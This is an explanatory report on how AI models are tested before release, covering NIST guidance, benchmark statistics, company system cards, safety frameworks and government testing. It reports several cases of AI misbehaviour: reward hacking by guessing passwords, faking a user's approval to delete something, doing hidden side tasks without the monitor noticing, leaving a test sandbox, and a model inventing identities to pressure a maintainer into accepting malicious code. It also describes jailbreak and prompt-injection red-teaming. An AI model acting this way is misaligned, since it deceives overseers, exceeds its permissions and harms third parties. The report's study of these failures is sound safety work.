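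AITE started with three tests and results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. Keeping the questions secret removes one source of error, but the initial tests concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, so developers can't yet learn much from AITE about whether a language model is safe to release. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on these few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks.

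A developer might also hesitate to hand over an unreleased model, even though NIST promises to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models.

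### Working out the margin of error

AI 800-2 tells evaluators to report the uncertainty of a score, for example as a confidence interval. How to calculate it depends on what the score is supposed to represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which is NIST's report AI 800-3, distinguish two quantities:

- **Benchmark accuracy** is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark.
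- **Generalised accuracy** is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included.

Suppose Wren's developer has finished tuning on other material and now tests Wren on 200 new programs, five times each. Wren gives 800 correct answers out of 1,000, or 80%. If the developer treats these as 1,000 independent results, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.025,

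or 2.5 percentage points.

But the developer then notices that Wren always gives the same answer to the same program. It was right all five times on 160 programs and wrong all five times on 40. The repeats therefore added no information about how Wren would do on other programs. There are really only 200 independent results, and the margin for generalised accuracy is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055,

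or 5.5 points. For benchmark accuracy, the margin is zero, because asking the same 200 questions again would produce exactly 80% again.

The difference could affect whether a model is released. Suppose the developer had promised to release Wren only if it was confident that the true rate was below 84%. The first calculation gives a range of 77.5% to 82.5%, which would meet that condition. The correct range for similar programs is 74.5% to 85.5%, which includes 84%, so the developer would have to hold Wren back.

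Most models are less consistent than Wren. In general, with *n* questions and *k* attempts at each, the margin for generalised accuracy is

1.96 × √(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)).

Here *B* is the variance between questions, which is large when the model finds some questions much easier than others. *W* is the average variance within a question, which is large when the model often gives different answers to the same question. For benchmark accuracy, the *B* term drops out because the questions are fixed. Three models that all score 80% on the 200 programs can therefore have quite different margins:

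| How the model reaches 80% | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on 160 programs and always wrong on 40 | ±0 points | ±5.5 points |
| Always right on 128, always wrong on 8, and right half the time on 64 | ±1.8 points | ±4.3 points |
| An 80% chance of being right on every program | ±2.5 points | ±2.5 points |

For Wren, even 50 attempts per program would leave the margin at 5.5 points, while doubling the number of programs to 400 would reduce it to 3.9. Setting questions aside for tuning also widens the margin, because fewer remain for the final test. If the developer had only 50 programs left, the margin would be about 11 points.

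All of this assumes that the 200 programs are like a random sample of the programs the developer cares about. If the test programs are all short and criminals attack long ones, the true error could be much larger than 5.5 points, and the formula would not reflect this.

#### What a mixed model adds

AI 800-3 also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). This is a statistical model that evaluators fit to the test results, and other fields have used it for a long time. A simple version gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and relates them to the probability *p* of a correct answer:

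log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

An AI model with an ability of 1.4 would have about an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2.4. The generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a wider distribution, so it can estimate how the AI model would do on questions that aren't in the benchmark.

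Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the GLMM's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods but had narrower margins of error. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so the higher-scoring model in such a pair may not be any better at that kind of question.

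The method also gives information about the questions. Chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels only weakly predicted how well the models did. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Some table questions were much harder than others. On the logic task, the models were more likely than on the table task to get the same question right once and wrong the next time. A developer could investigate the hard table questions one by one, but finding a few bad questions wouldn't fix the inconsistency on the logic task.

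The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, including one about how question difficulty is distributed. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. A small company that only wants a correct margin of error could use the simpler formula and add more questions.

### Reporting the result

AI 800-2 advises evaluators to share the details of the test and limit their claims to what it measured. For example, Wren's developer could list the test settings and report that Wren found the planted flaw in 80% of 200 short programs, with a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points for similar programs. That result wouldn't support a claim that Wren finds 80% of software flaws in general.

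NIST also describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to go further and treat transcripts as a precondition for any serious safety evaluation of agents. When they examined full transcripts from a customer service benchmark, the most common violation they found was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which they would not have seen from the final accuracy scores. Publishing transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities is risky, because a transcript of a successful attack also shows readers how to carry it out. A developer could give such transcripts only to government or third-party testers.

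### What benchmarks leave out

The network's advice doesn't cover how to build a new benchmark or interpret the results. It also leaves out red-teaming, tests of a model's tendencies, uplift studies and assessments by specialists, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. These are some of the most important parts of testing for a developer deciding whether to release a powerful model.

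In a related objection to AI 800-2, NFHA and the other civil rights groups ask NIST to recommend red-teaming, human review and field testing alongside automated benchmarks in high-stakes fields. NIST accepts that benchmarks can't meet every objective and expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. Its November 2026 draft on uplift studies covers one of these types and is open for comment until 22 February.

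In a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, NIST (2025) combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing, and summarised the different kinds of results in what it calls measurement trees. Because the results don't share a unit, combining them requires a judgement about how much each matters. For example, an evaluator would have to decide how to weigh a 60% benchmark score against three successful jailbreaks and a complaint from a field trial.

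In August 2026, NIST proposed the TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2), a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments for their own purposes. An assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For instance, a hospital buying a system to summarise patient notes might want to measure its accuracy, its privacy and the time it saves doctors. The hospital could test the system on old notes, have specialists try to extract private details, and run a trial on one ward. Organisations can choose different tests for different uses, which makes the framework useful for validation, but two organisations that follow it may produce results that can't be compared.

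### From a NIST draft to an international standard

NIST also wants to turn some of this work into international standards. In March 2025 it started its "zero drafts" pilot to write AI standards faster and let more people take part. It chose testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) and model and dataset documentation as the first topics, and released a detailed outline of the TEVV text for comment.

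If the American committee, INCITS/AI, proposes the finished draft and the international subcommittee SC 42 takes it up, its member countries negotiate the text through the usual consensus process and can change it as they like. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document after that. Because NIST proposes a high-level standard, specific advice, such as how to divide up test questions, may remain in NIST's own guidance.

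SC 42 also has its own series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119. In 2025 it published part 2, an overview, as a technical specification, which ISO can use when a subject isn't yet ready for a full standard. It plans further parts on verification and validation analysis and on red-teaming.

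## How do AI companies test their own models before release?

Developers run most of the tests on a new model. The largest companies publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model and also describes the tests and safeguards. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September and is about 200 pages long.

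Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors, released on 9 November.

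### Which copy to test

A model changes throughout training, so Anthropic tests several copies saved along the way, called snapshots or checkpoints. It bases its risk rating on the version it plans to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots.

Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its model that isn't trained to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. It used an early helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for expert red-teaming and for some of the automated biology tests.

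The helpful-only snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and Anthropic suspects that it had worse scientific judgement than the finished model. Poor judgement was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave for its biological risk rating, so the test may have made the model look somewhat safer than it is.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, produce and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

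The automated tests gave these results:

| Task | Mythos 5.1's result | Level Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by the companies that make it | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10, by at least one method |
| Predicting how well RNA sequences work | Above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above the 75th percentile |
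| Predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | Better than that model |

Mythos 5.1 passed most of these marks, but passing them doesn't put a model over CB-2. Anthropic considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging risk, and gives more weight to what happens when people work with the model.

In the expert red-teaming, specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters and such different ratings, the result depends a lot on whom the company asked.

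Anthropic also ran a tabletop exercise where teams of biologists and language model experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

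Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2, although this seems close to replacing specialists. Red-teamers reported that the model produced few original ideas and kept returning to the same design, and that its plans were overoptimistic. Some of its quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew the field caught such errors but others carried them forward, so a team without a specialist could fail without knowing why.

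*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the conclusion depends heavily on human-intensive evaluations. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark much more easily than they can reassemble a panel of weapons experts and get the same impressions from them.

### Cyberattacks

Anthropic switched off the safeguards for the hacking tests. In one test, it gave Mythos 5.1 a set of known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser and asked it to turn one into a working attack. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Mythos 5, released in June, had succeeded in 221, and Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, in 131. The test environment lacked some of the browser's normal defences, so the 98% success rate doesn't measure the chance of breaking into an ordinary Firefox user's computer.

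In another test, the model received no hints about where the flaws were. It found a way to at least crash the software in 79% of trials, but it hijacked the program, the top grade, on only 17 of roughly 830 targets.

Anthropic again has two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack methods but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and invent new techniques. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, said it was getting closer to Tier 2, and added safeguards to the public version that Tier 1 alone didn't require.

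### Do the safeguards hold?

Fable's cyber safeguard uses a small detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

To test Fable's safeguards, Anthropic uses an automated red-teamer, a helpful-only model that tries to get Fable to complete an attack inside a sealed environment, such as encrypting a victim's files and sending the key to the attacker. The red-teamer has 400 calls, is told when the safeguards have blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A program checks whether the attack worked. By this measure, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

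Anthropic also hired outside red teams and found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, meaning one that is easy to find and use and that unlocks many kinds of attack. However, one team produced working attacks in four sessions by asking Fable for harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the dangerous steps.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will obey them. Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker to do this and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without defences specific to prompt injection, 57% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 worked. All the successful attacks came through requests that the cyber filter had passed to Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable answered directly. With the defences on, 13%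 of attempts worked.

This attacker had practised on the same scenarios, so real attackers would probably do worse. But a company should still test the whole product as well as the model, because here a filter meant to prevent hacking had sent users to a model that was easier to hijack.

### Deception and other unwanted behaviour

Before release, Anthropic looks for unwanted behaviour in simulated conversations, training records and its own staff's use of the model. For Mythos 5.1, it generated tens of thousands of test transcripts. Experts read hundreds of them, and other models helped review the rest.

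In reinforcement learning, a model gets rewards for completing tasks. The training records showed that some of these tasks gave Mythos 5.1 a login screen but no password, and that it could earn a reward by guessing common passwords, such as "admin123". Anthropic then built a test with login screens in new settings. All of its released models tried to get in every time, and Mythos 5.1 took more drastic steps in about 20% of cases.

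Anthropic audited all its training tasks of this type and found that around half rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed those tasks from future training runs, which should help later models, but Mythos 5.1 still had the habit when Anthropic released it. The company's earlier checks had missed the loopholes because they used older, less capable models.

Monitoring of staff use found rarer incidents, which occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. In one, Fable 5.1 needed a user's approval to delete something, so it submitted a made-up quotation from the user. At a rate of 0.01%, ten million responses would include 1,000 incidents.

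Anthropic also measures how well a model could deceive if it tried. In LinuxArena, the model attempts a hidden side task while another model watches for suspicious activity. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in 22% of attempts when it didn't reason at length first, and in about 14% when it did. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 15% of attempts in both settings against a weaker monitor. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term deception in actual use.

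Internal tests missed some problems. An outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside the test environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but acknowledged that external evaluators had caught this case and several more serious ones. When it released Opus 5, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of the incidents.

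### From a result to a decision

Companies use frontier safety frameworks to set out how they will respond to dangerous capabilities. Typically, if a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before release. Under Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model at the CB-1 level needs real-time filters, controls on who is exempt from them, a way to respond quickly to jailbreaks, and security against theft of its weights.

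The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing such harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one.

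Companies also differ in who signs off on a release. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind relies on internal governance councils. At all three companies, everyone involved works for the company or sits on its board.

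*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the written policies of 12 companies. Only Google DeepMind covered all four risks the paper looked for: weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. OpenAI went into more detail on loss of control, with separate categories for risks such as a model copying itself or deliberately underperforming on tests. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail.

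#### Decisions between yes and no

Companies rarely respond to a bad test result by simply refusing to release the model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against making Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Two months later, the company released the more capable Fable 5 to everyone, with filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

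The filters were stricter in biology than Anthropic wanted. In August it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Safeguards can therefore change a lot after the tests that justified the release, so a red team's results from June may not apply in September.

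Anthropic also applies extra biological safeguards to models that it considers below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that many real decisions involve models that fall between the two thresholds, and proposes official warning levels for that range. Each level would depend on whether a model had removed a specific bottleneck in weapons development. Outsiders could then check why a company had added a safeguard, which they can't do if the company adds it out of general caution.

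According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the version of its policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. This suits a field in which models quickly become too capable for existing tests to measure, but it makes the company's decisions harder to predict.

### The biology judgement on Mythos 5.2

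In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The company had again asked teams to produce research plans with the model's help. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5.

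No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and presented small variations on existing work as new ideas.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, agrees with the decision but doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Each model does modestly better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the change is enough to cross the line. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have been enough. Someone may also find a way around the models' weaknesses after release. Anthropic had found that better prompts and tools reduced some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, although its lack of new ideas remained.

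Anthropic could have answered that question by setting a limit beforehand, even a somewhat arbitrary one. It could have announced, for example, that a plan scoring 6 out of 10 for feasibility would count as crossing CB-2, although a model might reach that score without being able to help with a real weapon.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said that reaching this threshold would require either a model that could replace its research staff or a dramatic acceleration, measured as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Days before the commentary on 5.2 appeared, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because the estimate is so close to 2, deciding whether the threshold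 has been met depends heavily on how Anthropic measures progress.

### What the company can see

A developer has several advantages over almost any outside tester, including access to the model's weights, which lets it examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1 and found signs that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. A tester who could read only the model's answers would have missed this.

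The developer also has the training data and the records of what it rewarded. Anthropic used these to trace the password guessing to its cause. The developer can compare early checkpoints with later ones and test versions without safeguards.

A company's staff know what its model is like to work with. Anthropic's main evidence that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace its researchers was that they had used it extensively and seen where it fell short. The company also has a test called CoBench, in which a model gets copies of code, logs and internal messages from the time of past engineering problems and must diagnose those problems, which Anthropic's engineers had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. An outsider couldn't build this test without access to years of private company records.

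If it has time, the developer can also fix the problems it finds by retraining the model or adjusting a filter, and then run the test again. By comparison, METR's outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's research abilities included ten business days of access to the model.

### Deadlines, missing reports and movable limits

Every extra week of testing delays a product. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Automation may speed up benchmarks, but it does less to shorten expert red-teaming.

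Companies also sometimes publish their reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, a shorter type of system card, about three weeks later. The company said the first version was an experimental release. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They add that a draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August.

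Long reports also leave things out, and the public can't judge whether the omissions matter. Anthropic used Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the alignment section for 5.1 with the company's internal messages. The model rated the draft accurate but noted that it described two other incidents only in aggregate. Anthropic said it needed permission from third parties to describe them, and considered them less worrying than the one it had reported. It has also withheld many of its measurements of research speed because it considers them sensitive.

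Cards can also contain mistakes. After publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. A public list of corrections is better than silent changes, but this error was in the summary, which is the part most people read.

The companies also set their own limits and interpret their own results. In a test of political influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but they leave the company without evidence that the model is below the threshold.

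### How good are the written frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 100% would mean a company had committed to all 65 in exemplary detail.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
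| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Of the other companies, G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new scientific advances.

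All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development. Seven scored zero for internal audit. Some commitments had also become weaker in later versions without a clear explanation.

The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The grades have other limits. The researchers assessed only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly, while one that broke detailed promises could score well. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

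## What do government testers do with an unreleased model?

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a company to hand over a model, so a government test begins with an agreement. The testers then choose tasks, run the model on them for a limited period, and report what they found to the developer and sometimes to the public.

### The agreements

The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the developers. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally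 binding.

When CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also reports that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

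The British government has its own memoranda with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and UK AISI says they all include commitments to work with the institute. *Updates on AISI's work* also lists a collaboration with Microsoft, which the institute announced on the same day as the American one.

NIST's two announcements don't set a minimum testing period, specify how long before release a company must provide a model, or require the company to act on the findings.

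### What the testers receive

Government testers may get a different version of the model from the one customers get. The version of OpenAI's o1 that the American and British institutes tested in late 2024 lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. It also made mistakes when calling software tools and formatting answers. The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

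Developers also often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Like Anthropic's helpful-only snapshots, these versions let testers see abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. In its hacking tests, UK AISI can similarly switch off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. Such tests measure what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, so they overstate what an ordinary customer could do.

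UK AISI runs its tests in its own research environment, on virtual machines that separate the model from the institute's other systems. CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified environments, which are useful because the questions themselves can be sensitive. A weapons specialist might reveal classified information just by typing a precise question about a warhead into a company's ordinary chatbot.

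### The joint tests of 2024

The two institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December, and published detailed reports on each. The models are now obsolete, but the reports show how a government test works in practice.

Each institute ran its own tests and discussed the methods and findings with the other. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe four steps for Sonnet:

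1. Staff tried early versions of the tests on a development set of tasks and read the results for signs that something was holding the model back.
2. They fixed the prompts and test environments.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings.

For many tasks, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out inside a sealed environment and added the result to the next prompt. This continued until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In the American hacking tests of o1, the model had ten attempts at each task and could send up to 100 messages per attempt.

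The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For Sonnet, the institutes also tested the safeguards and often got around them. They ran older models on the same tasks to judge whether a new model added anything. They compared Sonnet with its earlier version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Its best reference model | o1 | Its best reference model |
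|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the machine-learning test, 0% means the agent made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human improvement. The other scores are success rates.

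The table gives o1's apprentice-level score from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, their shorter summary, gives the score as 36%. Someone who read only the summary would think o1 scored well below the best older model, but in the technical report their scores are level.

Some of the differences are too small to mean much. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public hacking challenges and the best reference model solved 14. With so few tasks, the standard error of Sonnet's score is about

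√(0.325 × 0.675 / 40) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points, so a gap of 2.5 points tells us almost nothing. The result for o1 is more informative. It solved every challenge that any reference model had solved, and three more in cryptography that none of them had.

The testers' methods also affect the scores. The institutes compared o1 with four reference models, all of which they had also used in the Sonnet test a month earlier. None of the four solved more than 36% of the apprentice-level challenges in the Sonnet test, but the best of them solved 46% in the o1 test. The model versions were the same, so the change must have come from the testers' set-up, their scoring or luck. The institutes warn against using their comparisons to choose between models, partly because they had tuned their agents to work well with Sonnet.

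In biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Sonnet did much worse than human experts on everything except reading tables. With access to biology software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested both models in biology but didn't publish the results.

The institutes gave the developers their findings before release. The institutes acknowledged that their time and money were limited, and that users would probably find better ways to use the models. They also spent much less on running the models than paying people to do the same tasks would have cost, so the scores may be too low.

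Both technical reports warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe or suitable for release. In NIST's terms, the institutes measured the models but didn't verify them, because they had set no requirement for the models to meet. Others still drew conclusions from the results. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, says the Sonnet results revealed "significant shortcomings".

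### Hacking tests in 2026

UK AISI still publishes results from models it had access to before release. In April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic then offered only to selected partners. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

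The challenges test skills separately, but a real attacker has to combine many of them. UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the model has to complete 32 steps to gain full control of a company network, starting with exploring it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

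Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of the same model. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck, but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before, and a government that had tested only the first version would have missed that result.

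Neither range had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The institute also estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, before models stop completing it reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

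These estimates are rough. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) to keep results comparable, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate the figure.

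UK AISI also examines how models tend to behave. It tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage AI safety research if a company used them to help with it.

In September 2026, it published a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install. In simulations, Astra did so without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had released Astra that month, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a company simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both findings can be true, since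 a model may behave better in ordinary programming but worse when it has a reason to attack someone.

### When a test reached real people

In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but seven months later some models did.

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

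In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The test was partly to blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed its permitted scope to solve the task. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

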